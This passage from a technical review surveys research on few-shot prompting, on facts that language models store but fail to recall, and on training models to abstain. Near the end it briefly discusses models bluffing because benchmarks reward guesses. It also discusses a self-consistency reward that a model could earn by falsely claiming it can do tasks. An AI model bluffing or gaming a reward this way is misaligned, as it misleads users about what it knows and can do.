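- In *Absurd World* (2026), which sets puzzles in worlds with altered rules, DeepSeek-R1 got everything right without exemplars and 88% to 98% right with them.

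DeepSeek-R1 had no errors left to fix, so exemplars could only hurt.

Judging against a rubric differs from ordinary sorting because the prompt contains the rule. In *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment*, Fox, Robles and colleagues (2026) gave two AI tools a guide that teachers use to grade mathematics exercises by how much thought they require. Its four levels range from memorisation to "Doing Mathematics", which is for exercises that no standard procedure will solve. With only the guide, Google's Gemini classified 7 of 12 exercises correctly and Coteach, a tool for teachers, classified 6. Adding eight labelled examples raised Gemini's score to 8 and Coteach's to 9.

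The exemplars may have helped by making the task clearer. The prompt was only to classify an exercise as high or low in demand, but the correct answers used all four levels, which the exemplars showed as labels.

However, the evidence is weak. Across the two tools, adding exemplars corrected five classifications and made one wrong, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance 22% of the time if the exemplars had no effect. Fox and colleagues also changed the guide's file format when they added the exemplars. Coteach had got 9 right without exemplars seven weeks earlier, so changes in the tool could matter as much as the prompt.

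None of the five corrections involved the "Doing Mathematics" level. One exercise at that level asks for an equation for the cost of printing T-shirts, given a fixed fee of $15 plus $8 per shirt. In an earlier study by the same team, AI tools misclassified it 91% of the time, typically because they treated the clear pricing as a sign of a predictable method. A few labelled examples may not be enough to stop models from classifying tasks by surface features.

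### Finding hidden rules by experiment

Exemplars must serve a different purpose when the rules change from one test to the next. In the game Alchemy, a player tries to make stones more valuable by dipping them into potions that change their size, colour or shape. The potions' effects stay the same for an episode of ten rounds, then change. In *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments*, Sawyer, Ke and colleagues had several models play a text version of the game.

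Sawyer and colleagues compared the scores with those of a simple program that dips stones at random until one reaches the top value. With no help, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini beat the program by a significant margin, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o did not. For the few-shot test, they gave two models exemplars, each a complete first round that Gemini 2.5 Pro had played with different potion effects. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved slightly with one exemplar but did not improve further with more. GPT-4o got worse with one or two exemplars, though not with four. Each result comes from only ten episodes, so these small differences may be noise.

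The exemplars couldn't reveal what the potions did in the new episode. At best they showed a good way to experiment, which a model would have to work out from a long record of someone else's moves. Stating the game's permanent rules, for instance that potions come in pairs with opposite effects, helped much more. Claude, o4-mini and GPT-4o improved dramatically with these rules in the prompt. Asking a model to summarise after each round what it had learned also raised every model's score, even though that request contains no information about the game.

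Exemplars from other worlds can work well if the procedure stays the same. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, placed the names of fruits on a hidden grid. They showed a model a random walk between neighboring fruits on the grid and a few pairs of fruits two steps apart in the same direction. The model then had to name the fruit two steps from a new one. Complete exemplars with different arrangements of fruit raised accuracy for nine models from seven families.

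Matsutani and colleagues also tested whether the models represented the grid internally, by training a simple classifier to tell from a model's activations which fruits were neighbours. The classifier did equally well with and without exemplars in the prompt, so the models had a map of the grid even without exemplars. But erasing the map harmed the models' answers more when the prompt included exemplars, which suggests that exemplars made the models rely on it more.

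### One explanation and its exceptions

These results suggest that prompting helps when a model has the ability but misreads the task or the format, and that it helps little when the model lacks the ability or the instructions are already sufficient.

| Test and model | Change to the prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, LLaMA2 | searched wording | 34% | 71% |
| Mathematics, average of 14 models | thinking | 23% | 50% |
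| School mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | "Let's think step by step" | 67% | 81% |
| School mathematics, Mathstral | exemplars from the dataset | 84% | 74% at best |
| Common sense, average of 14 models | thinking | 75% | 76% |
| Classification, Llama 3.3 70B | two exemplars | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Rubric, Gemini | eight exemplars | 7 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Rubric, Coteach | eight exemplars | 6 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
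| Alchemy, GPT-4o | one or two exemplars | no better than the simple program | lower |

The explanation risks being circular, because one can always say that the model had the ability if some prompt works and lacked it if none does. Testing it requires evidence of the ability that doesn't depend on the prompt. The grid experiment provides this, since the map was visible in the model's activations before any exemplars helped. The false facts partially test the claim that prompting can't elicit what a model lacks. The model couldn't have learned them as true, and the search almost never found a prompt that produced them.

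The largest average gain in the table, in mathematics, came from letting models think, which gave them room to calculate rather than correcting a misreading. Models that had to answer directly could often plan a solution, so they had already understood the problem. They had the ability to solve it all along only if "ability" includes what a model can do with extra steps. In Alchemy, stating the rules improved scores by giving the models information they lacked, which isn't a matter of misreading either.

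The explanation also doesn't predict that exemplars can do harm. If Llama 3.3 70B already understood its classification task, two exemplars should have made little difference, yet its score fell by 0.27. Pushkin and colleagues describe a trade-off between guidance and distraction, in which exemplars show a model what to do but also push it towards a particular style and format. This explains the losses better, although it doesn't predict which models will do worse. A few-shot probe can therefore place a task outside a model's knowledge boundary even though the model would have passed without exemplars.

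## Knowledge that few-shot probes miss

A few-shot probe can miss facts a model has stored, as well as tasks it can do. Researchers call storing a fact *encoding* and call producing it on request *recall*. A probe tests recall, so a model that never gives the right answer may still have encoded the fact. *From Storage to Access* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers trained models on chosen facts, so they knew the models had stored them, but the models still couldn't produce some of them.

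Few-shot probes miss some knowledge because a wrong first token commits the model to a wrong answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) asked 16 open models factual questions in few-shot prompts and took the greedy answers. They then asked again, supplying the first token of the right answer. For answers longer than one token, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors.

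The first token is also a clue. Someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might guess Paris. Sok and colleagues therefore tested each question with two first tokens, one from the right answer and one from a wrong answer of the same type, to which the model gave about the same probability. If the token were only a clue, models should be equally confident after either one. The four models in this test were more confident after the right token in 60% to 67% of questions. That is well above chance, but it is weak evidence about any single fact. A model would also reach 67% if it recognised the right token in a third of the questions and guessed at random in the rest.

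Other methods of finding stored facts have the same problem, because anything that helps a model produce a fact may also supply the fact.

### Ranking answers instead of producing them

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge without requiring the model to produce anything. A model knows a fact to the extent that it ranks right answers above wrong ones. Take a question, some right answers, some plausible wrong ones, and a method S that scores each answer using information from the model. Then

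K = (pairs where S(right) > S(wrong)) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer).

K is AUROC computed within a single question, except that a tie counts as a failure. K depends on the scoring method, so one model can have several values of K for the same fact. A model has *hidden knowledge* if a score taken from its internal computations gives a higher average K than any score based on its output probabilities.

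One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table shows how three methods scored five candidate answers from Gemma 2 9B.

| Candidate | Right? | Probability of producing it | P(True) | Internal classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
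| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | near 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | lowest | 0.980 | 0.465 |

Two right and three wrong answers make six pairs, and K is the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. By the probability of producing each answer, "Volvo" beats "BMW Group" and "BMW engines" but loses to "BMW", while "Volvo Buses" loses to all three, so K is 2/6. By P(True), "Volvo" beats all three wrong answers, but "Volvo Buses" beats none and only ties with "BMW Group", so K is 3/6. The classifier gets all six pairs right. Adding a sixth candidate, "Stellantis", changes the three values to 3/8, 5/8 and 8/8. K depends only on the order of the scores, so it didn't matter that the classifier gave "Volvo Buses" less than an even chance of being right, because every other answer scored lower.

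The classifier reads the model's hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the question and answer partway through the calculation. It is linear, meaning it multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds the results. Gekhman and colleagues applied it to Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, which had answered each of about 1,700 hard-to-guess questions 1,000 times. For 64% of questions, the reference answer wasn't among the sampled answers, so they added it to the candidates.

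The classifier gave a higher K than any output-based score for every model and every relation. The gap averaged 40% in relative terms (for example, a K of 0.70 instead of 0.50) and ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was always the best output-based score, and Llama's gap is small because P(True) did especially well for that model. Models can therefore sometimes confirm an answer that they would hardly ever produce.

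The most extreme cases are the 9% of questions for which the right answer ranked first but was never sampled. The share falls to 7.2% when counting only those where the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 1%. Luck can't explain many of these cases. On questions about spouses, the models produced over 200 different wrong answers per question on average, so random scores would rarely put the right answer first.

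Hidden knowledge of this kind is hard to use. Picking the answer the classifier scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised average accuracy from 21.2% with greedy decoding to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the reference answer had always been among the candidates.

### Could the classifier be supplying the knowledge?

A classifier trained on facts might learn some of them itself. To guard against this, Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 questions that didn't appear in the test. For marriages, they also made sure that nobody named in a training question was the answer to a test question, and that nobody named in a test question was the answer to a training question. Otherwise, the classifier could learn a couple from a question about one spouse and recognise it in a question about the other. Half as much training data worked almost as well, which suggests that the classifier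 wasn't relying on facts it had learned in training.

They also trained the classifier only on questions that the model had answered correctly with greedy decoding, pairing each right answer with a wrong one from the same model. Otherwise, most wrong answers in the training set would come from questions that the model didn't know. The classifier might then learn to detect unfamiliar questions, which wouldn't help it choose between two answers to the same question.

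Another useful test is to try a classifier on facts that the model can't have stored. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *LUMOS* with OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. They wrote some multiple-choice questions from passages in that data and others about events after the models' release. In zero-shot tests, linear classifiers scored 71% to 83% on the facts from the training data and 51% to 64% on the later ones. So such a classifier doesn't score well on every set of facts. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because Ye and colleagues removed any later question that one of the models could answer, and the two sets cover different subjects.

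Another objection is that the supposedly hidden knowledge may already be visible in the model's output probabilities. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, tested a skill rather than facts by asking the very small model Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. It answered "yes" every time and was right half the time. A classifier on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, but the balance between the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" already gave 0.89. The model favoured "yes" so strongly that the difference never changed its answers. Moving the cutoff between the two answers raised its accuracy to 81%, and so did four exemplars in the prompt. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the classifier's lead over the output probabilities shrank to 0.008.

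*Inside-Out* partly meets this objection, because the classifier beat P(True), which is also a balance between two possible verdicts. Villuri and colleagues' second result is more troublesome. When models wrote out conclusions in their own words, ten features of the visible text, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the hidden states did.

The classifier in *Inside-Out* was trained on right answers that matched the dataset's wording exactly and wrong answers sampled at a temperature of 2, which tends to produce strange text. It may have learned partly to give well-formed names higher scores, and the reference answers added to the candidates are always well formed. This could account for some of the 9%. Testing a second classifier that uses only the text of the question and answer would show how much.

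### Testing encoding and recall separately

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) test encoding by behaviour alone, so they can include commercial models whose hidden states are private. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, consists of 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. One of these facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

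Two tests measure encoding. In one, the model gets the page's text up to Paterson's name and has to continue it. In the other, it gets the same text followed by a question about who the bassist was. The passages are typically about 100 words long and resemble what the model probably read in training, so they should help it produce the fact if anything can.

Four questions, asked without the passage, measure recall. Two ask in different words which bassist formed the band, and two reverse the question by naming Paterson and asking for the band.

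Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models. Each model answered every item eight times at a temperature of 1, and it passed an item if most of its answers were right, not counting refusals and answers too vague to mark. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either encoding test, and as known if it passes all four questions. The models always took the encoding tests without thinking, but answered the questions both with and without it. The researchers then sorted the facts into five profiles.

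| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Recall with thinking | yes | only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Recall failure | yes | no | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Encoding failure | no | no | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% | 85.2% |
| Inference without encoding | no | only with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

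GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models, which were at the frontier when the study began, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. When they answered without thinking, they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of all the facts despite having encoded them (26% for Gemini 3 Pro and 34% for GPT-5).

Some of this gap comes from the scoring rules, because passing one test out of two is much easier than passing four out of four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would "encode" 99% of facts and "know" only 66%, even if the passage made no difference. Real results aren't independent, but the four-question rule clearly affects the size of the gap. GPT-5 failed to recall 35% of its encoded facts under that rule, and 17% when only the two direct questions counted.

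Larger models in the Gemma 3 family store more facts and also recall a larger share of what they store. Direct recall rises from 6% of encoded facts in the 1-billion-parameter model to 47% in the 27-billion-parameter one. Calderon and colleagues suggest that larger models store more without necessarily recalling better, because the share of recall failures grows with size in this family. But that share can grow even as recall improves, because only encoded facts can count as recall failures and larger models encode more of them.

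### Rare facts and reversed questions

Recall failures are more common for some kinds of fact, such as rare ones. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited fifth of pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones.

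Ye and colleagues report a similar pattern in OLMo 2 for things that appear only once in its training data. Classifiers scored 84% on facts about them, while the models chose the right answer 54% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a guess is more likely to be correct when judging whether one answer is right than when choosing among several.

Reversed questions are harder to answer for a different reason, which researchers call the reversal curse. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) notes that a model that has learned "A is B" doesn't automatically answer a question whose answer is A. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked in the direction of the Wikipedia text and 74% when asked in reverse. This comparison could favour the direct questions, because the encoding tests ask for the same name as they do, but the difference remained when Calderon and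 colleagues included facts that the models hadn't encoded.

Reversed questions were no longer at a disadvantage when they were multiple-choice. Nine of the 13 models did better on reversed questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store the link in both directions but fail to recall it in one of them.

Multiple-choice results are weak evidence for that conclusion because a model can sometimes answer by eliminating options. The published example is a question about which band Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and Friends Again is one of the wrong options. If reversed questions tend to have wrong options that are easier to eliminate than those of direct questions, models could do well on them without having stored the reverse link.

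### When the passage gives the answer away

The encoding tests have a similar weakness, since a 100-word passage may contain enough clues to work out the missing name. One WikiProfile question is which institution received the fossil "Apex" on loan in December 2024, and the answer is the American Museum of Natural History. A model that had never read about the loan could make a good guess from a passage about a famous fossil.

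Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by having a language model select only answers that were hard to guess, and by testing encoding without thinking. Gemma 3 1B passed for only 14% of facts, so a weak model can't guess most answers from the passages, but a strong model may be much better at using the clues. The study lacks the natural control, which would be to run the same tests on facts too recent for the model to have read.

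The formula that corrects multiple-choice scores for guessing can roughly estimate how much inference could matter. If models can infer half of the facts they haven't stored, Gemini 3 Pro's score of 98% means it has stored 96% of the facts, and GPT-5's 95% becomes 91%. Gemini 3 Pro would have to infer about nine in ten of the facts it hasn't stored for its stored share to be as low as 80%, so the finding that the strongest models have stored most of these facts is fairly safe. For Gemma 3 27B, assuming that half can be inferred lowers the share from 76% to 53%, and many of its recall failures would then count as encoding failures.

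WikiProfile's design also makes high scores more likely. Its facts come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, which developers are likely to include in training data, so the 95% to 98% figure can't be assumed to hold for obscure facts in general.

### What thinking recovers

A correct answer that a model reaches by thinking is better evidence of stored knowledge than its first token or an answer it gives with a passage in the prompt, because thinking adds no outside information. If a model answers correctly this way more often than chance, it must have stored either the fact or enough information to work it out.

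In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of those they hadn't encoded. Thinking also helped most where recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20 percentage points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones, and GPT-5's disadvantage on reversed questions shrank from 9 points to 2.

Calderon and colleagues argue that thinking mainly helps these models find facts they have encoded. With thinking, the models gave the right answer in more of their eight attempts, which is evidence against the alternative that thinking just makes answers more varied, so that one is more likely to be right. The exceptions were the larger Gemma 3 models, which think only if the prompt tells them to. They became less consistent, so their gains may well come from variety. It is harder to rule out that the models deduce answers from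 other facts. A model that hasn't encoded a fact probably lacks the related facts too, so deduction, like recall, would work better for encoded facts.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied how thinking helps models recall facts. They turned thinking on and off in three models and sampled up to 100 answers per question. In some cases, thinking nearly doubled the share of questions with at least one correct answer, so sampling more answers without thinking did not make up the difference.

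Extra computation explains part of the benefit of thinking. When Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking was replaced with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, the model answered 26.2% of a set of hard factual questions correctly, compared with 20.6% without thinking. Including the sentence only once helped less.

Recalling related facts explains much of the rest. Without thinking, the model gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and got the right one. The researchers then switched thinking off and gave the model its own list with the answer removed, and it still got the tenth king right. On both of their question sets, such lists helped more than meaningless text of similar length.

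False facts that a model recalls while reasoning can also lead it to a wrong answer. On the hard questions, 41% of final answers were right when all the recalled facts were true, and 26% were right when at least one was false. Harder questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when *Thinking to Recall* compared attempts at the same question.

Reasoning models don't always use thinking well to recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that they recall facts better when the prompt tells them to think step by step, an instruction they don't need for mathematics. A probe that switches thinking on may still underestimate what a model has stored.

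### What an "unknown" label means

The two main studies define stored knowledge differently. In *Inside-Out*, a model fully knows a fact internally if a classifier can use the model's hidden states to rank the right answer above every wrong candidate. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, a fact is encoded if the model can produce it after reading the text that leads up to it. A model could pass one test and fail the other. For example, a classifier might rank "Volvo Buses" first using Gemma 2's hidden states, even if Gemma 2 writes "BMW" at the end of a passage about the B58. Another model might complete the passage correctly, but a linear classifier might be unable to pick out the answer from its hidden states.

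*Inside-Out* and the WikiProfile study give very different estimates of how often an "unknown" label is wrong. In *Inside-Out*, 56% of the questions never got a right answer, but the model had stored the answer to about one in six of these (9% of all questions). On WikiProfile, GPT-5 had encoded 88% of the facts that it couldn't recall without thinking.

Model size accounts for some of the difference. On WikiProfile, the equivalent figure is 14% for Gemma 3 1B, 36% for the 4B version and 53% for the 12B version. The labels also differ in strictness. WikiProfile counts a fact as not known if the model fails even one of four questions, including the reversed ones, and SliCK would label many such facts MaybeKnown. SliCK's Unknown label requires 170 wrong answers, which is closer to the rule in *Inside-Out*.

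For a small model and obscure facts, SliCK's Unknown label is therefore probably right in most cases, though the model may have stored a noticeable minority of those facts. For a frontier model and facts from Wikipedia, failure on a few direct questions is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the fact. A researcher who needs facts that the model lacks should also test it with thinking and with the source passage, and drop any fact that it gives correctly in either test. Facts from after the model's training are even less likely to be stored in it.

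The distinction also affects how a developer can fix a wrong answer. If the fact is missing, the model needs new training data or a search tool. If the model has the fact but rarely produces it, reinforcement learning can make the right answer reliable without teaching anything new, according to *Beyond Reasoning* (2026). But this works only if the right answer sometimes appears in the model's samples. It therefore suits facts that SliCK labels WeaklyKnown better than the hidden facts that *Inside-Out* found, which didn't appear once in 1,000 tries.

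## Training models and detectors on the known and unknown labels

With the SliCK labels, Gekhman and colleagues could mix facts labeled known or unknown to PaLM 2-S in any proportion and see how each kind affected training. Other researchers use similar labels to teach models to decline questions, or to build detectors that predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. Nearly all of this work concerns facts rather than whole tasks.

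### What learning unknown facts does

Gekhman and colleagues built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts, and trained a model on each for 50 passes. The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on separate test questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes, when it had learned most of the known facts but only a few of the Unknown ones. Its test accuracy then fell as it learned the remaining facts.

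Gekhman and colleagues removed the Unknown facts and trained on what was left, to test whether those facts did harm themselves or only took up space that known facts could have filled. When its performance peaked, the model did almost equally well with and without the Unknown facts. After 50 passes it did worse with them, and the gap grew with their share of the training set. Unknown facts therefore do harm only once the model learns them.

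A simple formula summarises the effect on test accuracy, in percent:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned / all training facts) − 8.3 × (Unknown facts learned / all training facts).

Learning an Unknown fact lowers accuracy slightly more than learning a known fact raises it. The formula is approximate. For a model that has learned everything in a half-known, half-Unknown set, it gives 36.4%, while the measured accuracy was 38.8%. On seven relations that did not appear in training, the coefficients were +3.2 for known facts and −3.0 for Unknown ones. So learning the locations of unfamiliar places can make a model worse at answering questions about founders.

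Early stopping, which means ending training when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaks, avoids most of the harm. With the half-and-half set, accuracy at that point was 43.0%. But a model trained on many tasks at once may peak at a different time on each, in which case leaving out the Unknown facts may be safer.

Training on the facts the model knew best did not give the best results. The next table shows test accuracy after training on facts with a single label, and on a mix of labels in the same proportions as the whole dataset.

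| Training facts | At the best point | After 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% |
| Natural mix | 43.5% | 41.8% |

Training on MaybeKnown facts worked better than training on HighlyKnown ones, mainly because it improved the model's accuracy on other MaybeKnown questions, from 60.1% to 69.9% at the best point. Presumably, the MaybeKnown examples trained the model to recall facts that it could produce under only some prompts, and facts it always recalled provided no such training.

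### A habit of guessing, or forgetting?

The older, behavioural explanation for the harm is that training a model on facts it doesn't know rewards it for answering without knowledge, so it learns to guess. Gekhman and colleagues favoured this account because the damage spread to unrelated questions. Kaplan and colleagues tested it against two others. New facts might push out old ones because the model has limited room, or they might interfere with old facts that the model represents similarly.

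They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts and tested it on other HighlyKnown facts. Accuracy reached 93% and then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the Unknown facts. When they trained without the Unknown facts, accuracy ended at about 96%.

They then taught the model which countries various invented places were in. Some of the places had names spliced together from real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both sets of facts completely. Training on a million facts about the name-like places lowered its accuracy on held-out known facts by 39 points, but training on facts about random identifiers never lowered it by more than 4 points at any scale.

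Kaplan and colleagues also tried spliced names with 10,000 facts, replacing one or two tokens in the names with identifier fragments. They measured similarity before fine-tuning, as the cosine similarity between the model's representations of the invented places and of real cities.

| Names of the invented places | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
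| Spliced, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Spliced, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Spliced | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Interference explains both results. If the harm came instead from a habit of guessing, all four sets should have done about the same damage, because each one trained the model to answer 10,000 questions about places absent from its earlier training. If it came from a lack of room to store new facts, a million facts should have been harmful whatever the places were called.

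Kaplan and colleagues also offer a theory of how it works. They treat the model's factual memory as a table that links an internal representation of each subject, k, to an answer. Learning a new fact changes the score of a given answer for an old subject by

change = η × A × (k_new · k_old),

where η is the learning rate, A depends only on the answers involved, and the last term is the overlap between the two subjects. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes the model towards saying that Milan is in Greece too. An identifier that barely overlaps with Milan leaves it almost untouched. The theory predicts which names will do more damage but not how much they will do.

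This is strong evidence against guessing as the main cause of these errors, but models might still learn to guess. The test questions all had answers the model knew before fine-tuning, and it had no practice at declining, so the experiment measured forgetting. The same training might still make a model more willing to answer questions it should decline. A habit learned from questions about "Loc_fcfb46ee" might also apply only to questions that look like them. Gekhman and colleagues found less harm on new relations, which fits interference, but the benefit of known facts shrank by about as much, so that comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

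If interference is the cause, a developer can reduce it without giving up the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues used *self-distillation*. They trained the model on known facts for one pass, froze a copy and continued training with a penalty for drifting away from that copy:

total loss = error on the training answers + λ × KL(copy, model).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from the copy's, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With this penalty, accuracy on held-out known facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. Penalizing changes to the parameters themselves worked much less well, leaving held-out accuracy at 78% to 84%, compared with 91% under self-distillation.

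A developer who doesn't want the model to learn new facts can train only its attention layers. Trained this way, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned 1% of the Unknown facts and kept an accuracy of 93% on the held-out ones. Self-distillation and attention-only training also worked on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset for teaching models to follow instructions. Ordinary fine-tuning on these examples lowered factual accuracy by 7.4 points from its peak, compared with 1.7 for self-distillation and 0.9 for attention-only training. A judge model rated the answers about as highly after self-distillation as after ordinary fine-tuning, and slightly lower after attention-only training.

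### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

Unknown facts can also serve as examples of what to decline. R-Tuning, an early method, tests a model on a set of questions, replaces the reference answer with "I don't know" wherever the model was wrong, and fine-tunes the model on the result. Gekhman and colleagues did much the same with their half-and-half set. Accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, but it answered only 58.7% of the test questions, so it answered about 36% of the full test set correctly.

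| What the model learned to say for Unknown facts | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real answer | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |

The relabelling removed well over half of the wrong answers, but it also lowered the share of questions answered correctly by 6.7 percentage points. If the model's other answers stayed the same, it would have got about one in six of the declined questions right. Relabelling also protected the model from overtraining. After 50 passes, accuracy on the answered questions was still 61.8%, though the share answered had fallen to 55.6%. Either explanation of the harm would predict this, since the model no longer learned new facts or practised answering without knowledge.

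Most tests would nevertheless rank the model that declines below the one that guesses, because they count only right answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that such scoring is a major reason models still guess when they don't know the answer. If "I don't know" scores zero, like a wrong answer, a guess can't lower the score and may raise it. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives partial credit at most. In one of their examples, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, although the prompt asked it to answer only if it knew.

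They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold t, and that a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. A model with a probability p of being right then expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

by answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A wrong answer costs 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for the middle case, but its formula gives 3.) By this measure, Gekhman and colleagues' relabelled model beats the other one as soon as a wrong answer costs more than about 0.19 points, which corresponds to a threshold of only 0.16.

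The argument about incentives is sound, but Kalai and colleagues didn't train models under both kinds of scoring, so it isn't clear how much bluffing a change in scoring would remove. They also don't blame scoring for every error. They argue that a base model's error rate on arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, should be at least the share of those facts that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even before scoring has any influence on it.

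### Borderline questions

R-Tuning judges each question by whether the model answered it correctly, so a lucky guess counts as known and a badly formatted right answer may count as unknown. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, try to remove these errors by dropping borderline questions before training. Their method, GeoDe, has four steps:

1. Ask the model 10,000 questions from TriviaQA and record which ones it gets right.
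2. Train a linear classifier to predict those results from the model's hidden states.
3. Apply the classifier to new questions and keep the 25% that lie furthest from its dividing line.
4. Fine-tune the model to answer the questions on one side of the line and say "I don't know" to those on the other.

For the questions closest to the line, the classifier's AUROC was below 0.6, so its labels there were not much better than guesses.

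An and colleagues score models out of 100, and a model scores high only if it both answers what it knew and declines what it didn't. Qwen3-8B scored 75.0 on TriviaQA with R-Tuning and 77.6 with GeoDe. It scored 73.2 when they instead kept the questions nearest the line between known and unknown. The last result exaggerates the harm of borderline questions because their labels came from the same unreliable classifier.

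Repeated sampling can also find borderline questions. A stricter version of R-Tuning draws ten answers per question and keeps only the questions where all ten are right or all ten are wrong. It scored 76.2, about halfway between the other two. It did worse than only one of GeoDe's two versions, although An and colleagues call it inferior to their method. The other version, which reads the hidden state after the model has answered, scored 75.6 on TriviaQA and tied with repeated sampling on a second dataset. Dropping borderline questions helps a little, and a classifier seems to find them not much better than repeated sampling does.

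Most borderline questions would probably be MaybeKnown or WeaklyKnown under SliCK. MaybeKnown facts were the best for teaching PaLM 2-S to answer, so a fact that is a poor example of when to decline can still be useful in other training, where it is paired with its real answer.

The choice of score can matter more than the choice of method. An and colleagues also gave models a document containing the answer along with each question. The table compares the original model with GeoDe and with Probe-Tuning, which takes its labels from a classifier but keeps the borderline questions. (The versions shown also read the hidden state at different points.)

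| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention training | 71.2% | 28.8% | 0% | none |
| Probe-Tuning | 67.3% | 13.0% | 19.7% | 61.0 |
| GeoDe | 55.8% | 9.2% | 35.0% | 69.3 |

GeoDe has the better combined score, but Probe-Tuning leads by 54.3 to 46.6 if each wrong answer loses one point. GeoDe scores higher only when the penalty is more than about 3 points, which fits users who want an answer only if it is at least 75% likely to be right. An and colleagues also found that including more answerable questions in training raised the shares of both right and wrong answers. They conclude that this kind of training can't remove needless refusals and wrong answers at the same time.

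### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

*KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) uses no correct answers, and covers tasks as well as facts. A model generates tasks that it labels feasible or infeasible for itself, then classifies each one eight times. The reward for reinforcement learning is the share of those classifications that match the majority. After 30 rounds, Llama 3.1 8B's score on a test of self-knowledge rose from 33.6% to 43.0%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 39.2% to 48.3%. The paper's headline gain of 28% is a relative increase, equal to 9 percentage points.

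This test also mostly measures consistency. It checks whether a model's later judgement of a task matches the one it made when it proposed the task. Even after training, the two matched less than half the time. The model never attempts the tasks, so it would earn the full reward if it claimed all eight times that it could do something it can't. Kale and Dhami also had to filter out tasks that mentioned images or video, because these made it easy for the model's judgements to agree.

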